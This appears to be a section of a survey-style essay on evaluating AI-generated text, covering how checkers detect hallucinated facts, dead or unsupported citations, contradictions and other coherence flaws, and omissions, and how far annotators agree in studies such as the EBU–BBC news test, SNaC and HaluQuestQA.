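Excluding law was probably stricter than necessary. The EBU and BBC journalists found a false claim in a Perplexity answer that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. If a claim specifies the country and date, a lawyer can often use the statutes to determine whether it is true, though not where courts have yet to interpret a rule. Alansari and Luqman similarly put the year in the question when asking about tax rates, as in "How much is the VAT in Qatar in 2025?"

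References also help when a question contains a false premise. One contest question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered "In the year 1945". He did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus, as the reference answer states. The annotators labelled the model's answer a hallucination because it accepted the false premise. An annotator who had only a biography listing the year might have marked it correct.

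The contest's second data set contains 4,000 answers about history, science, geography and Islam. Annotators had to reject an answer if any part was wrong, including a quotation or a verse number. Their kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 for its precise type. FRANK's annotators also agreed less about categories than about whether a sentence was wrong, but the gap was much larger.

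Agreement on longer texts is lower. Hirsch and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.71 on 50 sentences from research reports, although their annotators only had to compare each sentence with the notes behind it, not judge whether it was true. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often about medical answers, but mostly on sections that earlier readers had disagreed on. The comparison with HalluScore is therefore rough, but it suggests that agreement of 0.94 is a poor guide to how well fact-checkers will agree on an ordinary paragraph.

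### Answers to news questions

For a study by the EBU and BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

| Criterion | Answers with a significant problem |
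|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

These are percentages of answers, not claims, so a long answer had more chances to fail. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while the other three products each had them in less than 25 percent. Rates of accuracy problems were similar for all four, between 18 and 22 percent.

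The figures describe products that their makers have since replaced, and the study's design may have inflated some of the results. Each question included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which could have led the assistant to attach that broadcaster's name to claims from elsewhere. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the report calls for more control over how AI companies use their content.

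The BBC had run a smaller study of its own answers six months earlier, so its results give a limited view of change over time.

| Significant problems in the BBC's answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The first round covered 362 answers and used paid versions of three of the assistants. The second covered 237 answers and used only free versions, so better products can't easily explain the improvement.

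The share of answers with significant problems other than sourcing ranged from 9 percent for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48 percent for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The report attributes the high rates to fast-moving stories, complicated detail, and topics that mix fact with opinion. Such problems appeared in 46 percent of answers to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", although anyone could look up the method. They appeared in only 16 percent of answers to "Why does Trump want to buy Greenland?", although nobody can observe a motive. Assistants evidently make many errors that are easy to check, and journalists can be satisfied with a hard-to-check answer if it reports what people have said.

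*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false premise. The test doesn't show whether answers to ordinary news questions have improved since 2025, because every question was misleading, and a system can learn to be suspicious of misleading questions while still getting dates wrong.

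### Errors that take a specialist

Journalists could confirm most errors in news answers by looking something up, but scientific answers contain errors that a reader needs training to suspect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied Mixtral 8x7B's answers about scientific papers. Mixtral is an open model that was already old when their paper appeared.

When a scientist asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and built a consistent explanation on that reading. In the scientist's field, BVI stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", and the physics is different. In another case, the model explained that a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A specialist objected that it works by diffraction, as its name implies. Both errors are easy to confirm in a textbook that defines the terms, so expertise matters mainly for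 noticing them.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also compared how domain experts and the system's developer separately described the flaws in the first 68 answers. Together they used 49 different labels, of which 20 were shared, 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. When an answer misplaced a series of microphone tests in time, the expert recognized a mistake in chronology, but the developer, who had no way of knowing the order was wrong, recorded only a lack of detail. However, two people can also use different labels for the same flaw.

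The scientists caught misreadings of their work that a layperson would have accepted, but they were much worse at catching invented bibliographic details. Of the ten who later assessed answers about their own papers, only one noticed such an error unaided, and that was because it involved the scientist's own name. With a checklist, the number rose to eight according to a table in the paper, although its text lists only five. Anyone with the cited paper could have confirmed these errors without scientific training. For instance, the model cited page 13 of a ten-page article and Table 19 of a paper with four tables.

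### When the cited page does not exist

A citation makes a claim easier to check because it identifies the evidence. It can fail because the cited page doesn't exist, exists but doesn't support the claim, or supports the claim but is a poor authority. Checkers can usually agree on whether the page exists and often on whether it supports the claim, but they agree least on whether it is a good authority.

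Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models gave in answers to 100 research questions. They requested each link automatically and, if it returned an error or failed to connect, looked for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. They classified dead links with an archived copy as stale, because the pages had evidently existed once, and those without one as hallucinated.

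| Model | Dead links | Of all links, dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Across all ten models, which date from 2025 or earlier, 5 to 18 percent of links were dead and 3 to 13 percent had no archived copy. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the model made them up. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once worked, so developers might be able to fix them with a fresher search index.

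The check is not conclusive. It is easy to tell whether a link works today, unless the page blocks automated visitors, but whether it ever worked must be inferred from an incomplete archive. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated and raise the rate. The agent's own log would be stronger evidence because it records the pages the agent opened.

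Dead links are also easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in a sample of answers fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere, the paper lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as likely inventions, which is inconsistent with the 0.6 percent figure, but the improvement is large either way. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links. A browser check of 600 of these found that 89 percent were live or merely blocked.

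A working link can still lead to the wrong page. A tool that checks only whether links work would pass every link in an answer that cites a broadcaster's home page for each of its claims.

### When the page does not support the claim

To check a citation, a checker treats the cited page as the source and judges whether the claim is faithful to it. Paraphrase and background knowledge cause the same difficulties as in other faithfulness checks, but all checkers are looking at the same page. In one of the clearest cases in the EBU and BBC study, Gemini attributed claims about Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of them.

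Research agents make it harder to find out how such errors arise, because several models handle the information in turn. In a typical system, searchers summarize web pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues check each agent's sentences against the material it received and sort the failures into four types. Suppose the coordinating agent for a report on Mill Street receives these notes:

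> The council voted 7 to 4 for closure (source A). Visits fell to 22,000 (source B). The roof leaks.

| Error type | Sentence in the report | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The council voted 8 to 3 for closure (source A). | The notes don't support the claim. |
| Uncited input reliance | The roof leaks (source A). | The notes give no source for the leak. |
| Uncited output | The council voted 7 to 4 for closure. | The agent left out the citation. |
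| Insufficient citations | Visits fell to 22,000, and the council voted 7 to 4 for closure (source A). | Source B is missing. |

Only the first row misreports the notes. The roof may well leak, and the last two sentences fully agree with the news item. A citation recall of 59 percent therefore does not mean that 41 percent of a report's claims are false.

One evaluation method tested AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, on 20 research tasks and traced 84.7 percent of the errors in its final reports to the coordinating agent. About 30 percent of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest involved citations. The coordinating agent's large share is surprising because, when the method sampled each agent's work separately, the coordinating agent made mistakes in 31 percent of its sentences and the researcher in 71 percent.

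This is partly because of how the method assigns blame. It works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent whose output doesn't match its input. If a researcher invents a claim and the coordinating agent then drops its citation, the coordinating agent gets all the blame. The 84.7 percent figure is therefore based on where a sentence last went wrong, which is not always where the first error occurred. Many of the researcher's bad sentences may also never have reached the report.

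The results differed greatly between systems. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small open model throughout, had a citation recall of 7 percent, and 95 percent of its errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real page that didn't contain it. Readers may be especially likely to trust such a claim because it is precise and its link works.

GPT-5 mini made all these judgments. Its labels matched the human annotators' on 76 percent of the 50 sentences they had marked, so the smaller differences between agents may not be real. Hirsch and colleagues also told AI-Q's coordinating agent not to use uncited information, and citation recall on 50 tasks rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be partly due to chance.

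Before testing for support, the method removes links that the agent never retrieved, so a made-up link doesn't count as evidence. It doesn't test whether a real source is reliable.

### When the page is a poor authority

Some cited sources are obviously poor authorities. Gemini's answer about Musk treated a satirical Radio France segment as reporting, which the broadcaster's evaluator called a "big problem". Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Both claims drew on material in their sources, but a reader who knows that the first source is satire and the second is almost 20 years old will reject them, and few people would disagree.

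In other cases, whether a source is suitable depends on what the reader wants to know. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots returning material from Russian state media under EU sanctions. A checker can look up whether an outlet is on the sanctions list, so an editor could make authority a decisive check by banning every outlet listed. But the list records a political decision about outlets and doesn't assess individual articles. A state broadcaster is an excellent source for a question about what the Russian government tells its citizens.

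An answer can also rely on one respectable page while ignoring another that disagrees. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) groups this with favouring prominent sources, under "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias". The neglect is easier to verify, because anyone who opens both pages can see that they conflict and that the answer mentions only one. Whether the agent relied too heavily on that page depends on how much trust each deserves, and two experts could disagree about that after reading everything the agent read.

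Published error rates rarely separate these failures. The 31 percent rate for sourcing errors in the EBU and BBC study includes claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and false statements about where information came from. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented links and misleading attribution as different errors, so a future study could count them separately. Until then, a high rate of sourcing errors might mean broken links that a short program could remove or weak sources that editors would have to debate one at a time.

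## Contradictions, unclear references and gaps between sentences

A text can be hard to follow even when every claim in it is true and properly cited. Flaws in coherence come from how sentences relate to each other, so an annotator can't find them by checking one claim at a time. Some are as easy to prove as a wrong vote count, while others bother only some readers.

Reinhart's three conditions, which guided Goyal and colleagues when they designed SNaC, can be used to sort these flaws. A text is connected if each sentence refers to the same thing as its neighbour or is joined to it by a relation such as cause. It is consistent if no sentence contradicts another, and relevant if each sentence bears on the text's topic.

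Connectedness in this sense concerns pairs of sentences, as Giora (1985), in *Notes Towards a Theory of Text Coherence*, explains. In a companion piece, *What's a Coherent Text?* (1985), Giora argues that such links are not enough, because every neighbouring pair can fit together while the whole does not. An invented passage about Mill Street has this problem:

> The council voted to close the library. The library has an oak staircase. Oak trees can live for centuries.

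Anyone can verify that each sentence repeats a word from the one before. Comparing neighbouring sentences won't show whether the staircase is relevant to the story.

### Self-contradiction

The Mill Street summary reports a vote of 8 to 3 for closure and then adds that only four councillors backed closure. A reader can tell that the two sentences can't both be true without seeing the news item, which makes self-contradiction even easier to check than a contradiction of the source. But the reader can't tell from the summary alone which sentence is wrong. Here both are wrong, since seven councillors voted for closure.

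Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal definition for stories. Let F be the set of statements that hold in a story f, and let φ be one of them. Then φ is a continuity error if the other statements imply that it is false:

isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

Here F \ {φ} means every statement in the story except φ. In the Mill Street example, both sentences about the vote meet the definition, because each implies that the other is false. A convention can decide which one counts as the error. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in long machine-written stories, treats the earlier statement as the fact and the later one as the error. By that rule, "only four councillors" is the error.

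Many contradictions don't follow from the words alone, so Ahuja and colleagues add a second definition that includes the beliefs readers bring to a story. One of their test stories opens on a late October afternoon and later mentions morning mist and "blooming branches". A reader has to know when trees flower to see that the branches conflict with the October setting.

Readers agree about some contradictions but not others. Suppose a story introduces Mary as a vegetarian and later has her eat a cheeseburger. One reader will think this is the author's mistake, while another will think Mary gave in to temptation. The example comes from the title of *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), a study of whether models recognize incoherent stories.

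A checker also has to consider who makes a statement and why. In a folk tale that Ahuja and colleagues used, Halvor tries to keep trolls away by telling one of them that his big cat is lying under the stove at home with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook this bluff for a continuity error, because the animal was really a white bear that belonged to a passing traveller. Surprise endings cause similar trouble, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a deliberate contradiction from a mistake.

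Even in legal documents, it can be unclear whether two statements contradict each other. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) used models to write legal documents for an invented aerospace company and plant six kinds of contradiction in them. One example gives a surplus of $12 million in one place and a deficit of $5 million in another, which is almost certainly a contradiction if both figures cover the same period. Another tells staff to submit something through the HR portal in one place and through "admin" in another. Those instructions conflict only if each route is meant to be the only one.

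### Wrong causes and wrong order

According to the Mill Street summary, the library's opening hours were cut because visits fell. This is plausible, since libraries do shorten their hours when fewer people come. A reader can find the error only by checking the news item, in which Councillor Adams says that visits fell because the hours were cut. A text with a wrong discourse link can therefore still be coherent, which is a good reason for FRANK to list such links with factual errors.

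Causal links and time order are easy to check when the text states them with words like "because" and "then". If the source says the council will remove the asbestos before selling the building, "The council will sell the building and then remove the asbestos" contradicts it. "The council will sell the building and remove the asbestos" is harder to check, because many people read "and" as "and then", but the sentence could be true in either order.

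A text can also imply a cause by putting two sentences side by side, as in "Visits fell. The council cut the opening hours." Checkers have to agree that the text implies this link before they can compare it with the source. An editor could ask several readers why, according to the text, the council cut the hours. If they all answer "falling visits", the text implies that cause, and it is an error if the source doesn't support it. If half of them answer that the text gives no reason, the error exists only for the readers who inferred the link.

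Pagnoni and colleagues define the link category broadly. They draw on rhetorical structure theory, a system for labelling how parts of a text relate. Its relations include background, elaboration and motivation as well as cause. A claim about cause can be false, but it is hard to see how a sentence's role as background could be false, even if the sentence is irrelevant or unhelpful.

### Unclear pronouns and unintroduced characters

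To check a pronoun, an annotator looks back for someone it could refer to. If "She blamed the cuts" appears in a summary that has mentioned no woman, the annotator can find the error in seconds, and it is hard to dispute. The check is harder when there are two candidates. In "Councillor Adams argued with Councillor Baker because she wanted to keep the library", "she" could be either councillor, but a reader who knows that Adams voted to keep it will choose Adams and may never notice the ambiguity.

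The FRANK annotators had just read the article, which is probably why so many of them accepted pronouns that referred to nobody in the summary. Someone who hasn't seen the source is best placed to notice an unclear pronoun, but checking whether a clear pronoun refers to the wrong person requires the source.

SNaC's category for unintroduced characters covers people who enter a story with no background or stated relation to the other characters. In one machine-written summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a Mr. Lorry explains things to Miss Manette before the reader has been told who he is. An annotator can check for this almost mechanically by finding the first mention of the name and looking for a description nearby. The exception for famous people makes the result depend on the reader, since a local paper could mention a councillor named Adams without explaining who she is. A publisher could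 remove most of that doubt with a list of names that need no introduction.

### Missing events and changes of scene

SNaC defines an event as missing when the text first mentions it as if the reader already knew about it. In another book summary, a painter writes a letter "expressing sympathy for her husband's suicide" to a Mrs. Morrison. Anyone can confirm by reading back that nothing earlier mentions a suicide. Some readers will be satisfied to learn of it from this phrase, while others will feel that they have missed a scene.

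A missing event can also look like a contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues describe a fairy tale in which a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon goes from sleeping to chasing the prince. The researchers call this a clear contradiction, but it isn't one by the strict definition, because the dragon could have woken up in between. Whether a reader sees a contradiction depends on how readily they fill in the missing step.

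An abrupt change of scene occurs when the people or surroundings suddenly change, or when a scene breaks off after wording that suggests it will continue. The *Tale of Two Cities* summary jumps from Miss Manette, who is about to travel to France, to Mr. Darnay on trial for treason. A human-written summary of the same passage introduces the trial with "Five years later, in 1780". An annotator can list the people, places and dates that changed and check whether the text signals the change. However, there is no agreed limit on how sudden a change may be, and novelists cut between scenes on purpose.

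### How far SNaC's annotators agreed

SNaC contains 160 machine-written summaries of books and films, all by models that are now obsolete. Three of the researchers annotated 10 of the summaries. After a qualification test and individual feedback, eleven crowd workers annotated the other 150, three to each summary. Together the two groups marked about 9,600 spans, and the researchers estimate that each summary contained around 30 coherence errors.

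Before building the scheme, Goyal and colleagues tried the usual method, a single coherence rating from 1 to 5. Three crowd workers rated 100 of the long summaries, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for crowd ratings of short news summaries in an earlier study. Agreement was much higher when annotators marked errors and the researchers counted any passage with at least one error as incoherent.

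| What annotators judged | Alpha, researchers | Alpha, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the whole summary, 1 to 5 | not measured | 0.19 |
| Any coherence error in a segment of a few sentences | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Any coherence error in a sentence | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Any language error in a segment | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The crowd's 0.69 is a fairer comparison with the 0.19 than the 0.90 is, because the 0.90 comes from three people who had designed the scheme. But the crowd workers still had more training than the ones who gave ratings. Yes-or-no verdicts also make agreement easier, because two annotators can both call a segment incoherent while objecting to different things. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Annotators who give a rating must weigh 30 errors of different kinds and express the result as one number, without instructions on how to do it.

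Rating agreement is low for stories as well as for these summaries. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a paper on training models to retell stories, cites a 2022 study in which three annotators rated stories on six criteria. Their agreement on coherence was 0.29, the second lowest of the six and well below the 0.48 for relevance.

To find out what the ratings measured, Goyal and colleagues compared each worker's rating of a summary with the number of errors the same worker marked in it. Ratings fell as errors increased, with a correlation of −0.34 for language errors and −0.26 for coherence errors. Abrupt changes of scene had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that people concentrate on grammar when they rate coherence. Their figures give this some support, but the difference is small, and the strongest correlation they highlight for a single coherence error (−0.29, for missing events)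 is stronger than the one for bad grammar (−0.25). All the errors together explain only about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, so most of what the workers were responding to remains unknown.

Automatic scores based on word overlap can't replace a check for these flaws. When Goyal and colleagues randomly shuffled the sentences of each book summary, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, stayed at 41.9. Repeating half of the sentences raised it to 44.7.

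### Why contradictions scored so low

Annotators agreed less on language errors than on coherence errors, although grammar has clearer rules than storytelling. The results for individual coherence errors, which compare annotators word by word, are even more surprising. The last two columns show how often a word marked by one annotator was also marked by another.

| Coherence error | Alpha, researchers | Alpha, crowd workers | Second mark, researchers | Second mark, crowd workers |
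|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintroduced character | 0.91 | 0.69 | 86% | 67% |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.57 | 0.30 | 62% | 35% |
| Missing event or object | 0.25 | 0.10 | 27% | 11% |
| Inconsistency | 0.18 | 0.13 | 20% | 14% |

Inconsistency is the only error on this list that an annotator can prove from the text, yet the researchers agreed on it least. The crowd workers agreed on it only slightly more than on missing events.

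Part of the difference in agreement comes from how annotators mark errors. An unintroduced character is usually a name, and the instructions told annotators to mark whole sentences for scene changes, so two people who notice the same error will mark nearly the same words. With an inconsistency, one person might mark a clause and another a single word. When Goyal and colleagues merged overlapping marks, alpha for inconsistency rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the share with a second mark rose from 20 to 37 percent. Merging doesn't help if one annotator marks the first of two conflicting statements and another marks the second.

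The rest could come from annotators missing contradictions. Readers can spot an unfamiliar name on its own, but to notice a contradiction they have to remember the earlier statement. The number of sentence pairs that could conflict also grows quickly with length, from 10 in the five-sentence Mill Street summary to 595 in a 35-sentence book summary. Li, Raheja and Kumar, who collected self-contradictory documents in *ContraDoc*, observe that people struggle most when the two statements are far apart in a long document on an unfamiliar subject.

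A calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose every marked error is real, and each of three annotators independently notices any given error with probability 0.3.

- All three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one notices it with probability 0.657.
- Exactly two notice it with probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189.
- All three notice it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

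Suppose three annotators each have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing an error. At least two of them notice it with probability 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216, and at least one does with probability 0.657. So two or more annotators find about 33 percent of the errors that anyone finds (0.216 / 0.657). Only one annotator marks each of the rest, even though every mark is correct and nobody disagrees about anything.

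The researchers' 37 percent for inconsistency would fit a noticing rate of about one in three, and their 86 percent for unintroduced characters would fit a rate of about three in four. These estimates are rough because SNaC counts words rather than errors, and because some contradictions are much easier to notice than others.

Real disagreement can produce the same number. Suppose all three annotators notice a passage every time, but each considers it a flaw with probability 0.3. Then 33 percent of the passages that anyone marks would get a second mark. Only showing each mark to the other annotators can distinguish this disagreement from missed errors. Nearly all of them should accept an error they had missed, but only about 30 percent should accept a disputed one.

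### What happens when annotators see the mark

Mantravadi and colleagues measured both stages. People who read the invented legal documents detected the planted contradictions in only 43 percent of cases. When annotators judged whether pairs of statements from the same document conflicted, they agreed on 96 percent, with a kappa of 0.91. Software had chosen the pairs and filtered out many doubtful ones, so the kappa is probably higher than it would be for contradictions in general. But the gap between near-perfect agreement and 43 percent detection is hard to explain unless readers overlooked contradictions.

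Readers can miss contradictions even in short stories. Ahuja and colleagues asked nine English students to look for planted contradictions in fairy tales and other stories averaging about 730 words. The students found only 64 percent of the contradictions, and 84 percent of the errors they reported were real. The researchers attributed most of the students' mistakes to overlooked details.

*Lost in Stories* reports more extreme results. Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted inconsistencies and hired two professional web novelists to find them. On average, the novelists found 14 percent according to the paper's detailed results, or 17 percent according to its text. Their detection rate was highest for inconsistent characters (24 percent) and lowest for factual details such as eye colour, names and numbers (7 percent), although contradictions in these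 details are the easiest to prove. The novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so haste probably explains much of their poor performance. The researchers also counted every planted error as real without having people confirm it.

People may accept a flaw because somebody has pointed it out, as some translators did with the false errors that Riley and colleagues planted. But when Ahuja and colleagues showed human annotators 145 errors that four models had reported in the original, unedited stories, a majority of the annotators accepted only 17. People who can check a proposed contradiction against a short text evidently reject bad ones.

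In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books. Four proofreaders marked confusing passages in the summaries and wrote a question about each, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" The central step was to show these marks to proofreaders who hadn't worked on that book and ask whether each passage was confusing. They said yes for 79.7 percent of the passages. The researchers used this check instead of measuring ordinary agreement because annotators in earlier studies had missed so many errors.

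That rate is far above the 30 percent that pure disagreement would predict in the example, and somewhat below what pure oversight would predict. It covers omissions, repetition and language errors as well as contradictions, so the rate for contradictions alone might be higher. A newer study, *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate for criticisms written by models. The researchers reviewed 320 editorial notes by two small models on generated stories of 20 and 100 pages, without knowing which system had written each story, and accepted 84 percent of the notes. The notes also covered sentence rhythm and chapter endings, and the researchers had built one of the competing systems.

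### Summaries and long stories go wrong differently

How often each flaw occurs depends on the task. In GPT-4's book summaries, the most frequent problem was a person, object or place that lacked an explanation. Proofreaders marked 4 to 7 of these per 100 sentences, depending on how the summary was assembled, but only about one inconsistency. These figures are from 2023, but the pattern has a general cause. A summary leaves out most of the book, often including the passage that explains what it keeps. When Goyal and colleagues had a GPT-3 model continue three stories freely, it repeated itself but introduced hardly any unexplained characters and made no abrupt changes of scene.

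Recent research on long stories has concentrated on contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues gave various models 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used another model, o4-mini, to check the stories for 19 kinds of inconsistency. GPT-5 had 0.11 detected errors per 10,000 words, or about one for every ten stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and the worst model, LongAlign-13B, had 3.7. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The checker found only 55 percent of the errors planted to test it, so it probably missed many real ones too.

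Conflicting details and problems with time or plot were the most common. On average, contradictions about geography appeared almost a third of the story's length after the statement they conflicted with, and contradictions about dates nearly as far. For sudden changes of narrator, the gap was only about 5 percent of the length. An annotator who reads a few paragraphs at a time could catch a narrator switching from "I" to "she", but would need notes or a very good memory to notice that a town's location had changed.

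Longer stories contained more errors, roughly in proportion to their length, but the number per 10,000 words doesn't always rise. *ConWriter* (2026), a paper on a system for keeping long stories consistent, points out that a few early errors count for less in this rate if the story continues without more. A story can therefore have a low error rate and still contain several contradictions.

### Why missing events are different

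If annotators disagree about contradictions mainly because they miss them, the same may be true of missing events, which scored almost as low. The agreement figures are consistent with this explanation. Goyal and colleagues compared one crowd worker's labels with the combined labels of two others. The others confirmed 88 percent of that worker's labels for unintroduced characters but only 31 percent for missing events. Agreement on missing events would be this low if each worker noticed about 17 percent of the real ones. The researchers believe that their workers' marks were mostly right but that they overlooked a lot.

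While training the workers, the researchers noticed that each had a different idea of which events needed more explanation. They concluded that people have fundamentally different notions of what a reader must know. In one example, a summary of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* says that Bathsheba dismisses a bailiff and "decides to manage the farm on her own", although it hasn't mentioned that she has a farm. Only one worker marked this omission.

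Suppose someone shows the phrase to the two workers who left it alone. One might reply that she hadn't noticed the gap and agree that it is a flaw. The other might reply that he had understood the phrase because the sentence told him Bathsheba has a farm. He accepts that the farm is new to the text and that "the" suggests otherwise, but he doesn't need an earlier sentence about it. No further evidence from the text will change his mind, whereas someone who denies that 8 to 3 conflicts with "only four" has made a mistake.

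Goyal and colleagues told annotators to count an event as missing if the wording strongly implies an earlier introduction, so "the farm" qualifies whether or not it confused anyone. This makes annotation more consistent, but it also counts some sentences that most readers would follow as errors. Chang and colleagues instead asked whether the passage was confusing, which measures what readers experience, but the answer can vary with the reader. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* describes the same variation in stories, where annotators filled gaps with their own assumptions and disagreed even about whether a story began in calm or in trouble.

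An editor could narrow the disagreement by specifying the reader, for example as an adult who hasn't read the book and won't look anything up. A summary for people who have just finished the novel could leave Bathsheba's farm unexplained. It also helps to have annotators write down a question, as Chang and colleagues did, because others can then look for the answer. One proofreader, who saw only the summary, asked about a mysterious man who introduces the hero to something called "Arrivalism". If the novel reveals who he is, the summary has left something out, but if the novel keeps him mysterious, the summary is faithful and the novelist intended the reader's confusion.

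## Missing and irrelevant content

A summary can be faithful, true and easy to follow and still leave out what its reader needed. To decide whether an omission is a fault, an annotator has to know what the summary is for. Comparing the summary with its source shows only what is missing, and a summary has to leave out most of its source. Evidence about the world doesn't settle the question either. Even if the council sells the Mill Street building tomorrow, a summary of the vote may have no reason to mention the sale.

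In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) argued that the right content and form for a summary depend on its purpose as well as its source. By purpose she meant the situation in which people will use the summary, who will read it, and what they will use it for. A marketing department preparing a sales drive and an engineer need different summaries of the same product report. She therefore dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion.

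The order of points in a source, and the space each one gets, don't always show what matters to a summary's readers. Sparck Jones argued that simply mirroring the source means assuming that these readers know as much about the subject as the source's readers do. That is reasonable for the abstract of a scientific paper, but not for a newspaper's summary of one. More than twenty years later, *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) repeated her complaint that researchers often overlook a summary's purpose.

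### Absent, and wrongly absent

Anyone who criticizes the Mill Street summary for omitting the library sale is claiming both that the summary doesn't mention the sale and that it should.

The first claim is about as easy to check as the vote count. An annotator reads five sentences and finds no mention of the sale. This is easier than confirming that a claim is missing from the source, because the summary is usually shorter. But annotators still need a rule about how explicit a mention has to be, just as they need one for "nearly halved". "The council is disposing of the site" reports the sale in other words, while "the building faces an uncertain future" only hints at it.

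The second claim depends on the reader and the length of the summary. The sale matters more to a neighbour than to a campaigner counting votes, and a ten-word summary has room for the closure and little else. An annotator who calls the sale a serious omission should therefore be able to say what it ought to replace. Here it could replace the false sentence about asbestos, but in a good summary every addition pushes out something that another reader might want.

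Specifying the reader and the length reduces disagreement about what a summary should include, but doesn't eliminate it. Two editors writing for the neighbours could still disagree about whether the sale matters more than the fall in visits. Some omissions can be identified without this kind of judgment. If a summary says the building will be sold but leaves out the condition about asbestos, the omission changes the meaning of the statement about the sale, so a checker can treat it as a question of faithfulness.

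### Off-topic content and excess detail

Irrelevant content is visible in the text, so disagreements are about whether it belongs there. They are much easier to settle when a passage is off topic than when it gives more detail than the reader needs.

In their instructions to annotators, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) treat two statements in an example answer as irrelevant. The question is what happens during a migraine that causes temporary vision loss. The answer begins "My wife gets these" and later adds that such migraines are not necessarily painful. Few people would defend the first statement, since the wife's health explains nothing about migraines. The second is on topic, and a worried reader might be glad to know it, even though the question didn't ask about pain.

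The instructions also say that deleting irrelevant content should not affect the quality of the answer. This test works well for the mention of the wife, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over the remark about pain, because annotators who disagree about what the reader wants will also disagree about whether the shorter answer is as good.

Too much detail may also be harder to recognize than too little. In *Autorubric*, a paper describing software for marking texts against rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash judge the length of 100 invented chatbot answers. It identified 70 percent of the answers labelled too brief but only 14 percent of those labelled too verbose. The labels were synthetic and no reader had asked the questions, so Gemini's threshold for too much detail may simply have been higher than the one used for the labels.

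### What experts marked in long answers

The instructions about migraines come from HaluQuestQA. Sachdeva and colleagues collected 698 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and paired each with its most popular human answer and an answer from an early version of GPT-4. Annotators with degrees in the relevant fields marked about 1,800 spans in five categories and gave a reason for each mark.

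| Category | Question | Expert's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Question misconception | How do prisoners get so muscular on terrible food? | Not every prison serves food without nutritional value. |
| Factuality | Why can't some countries make nuclear weapons? | The answer wrongly calls uranium rare. |
| Relevance | Why is it taboo to talk about wages? | Part of the answer contributes nothing. |
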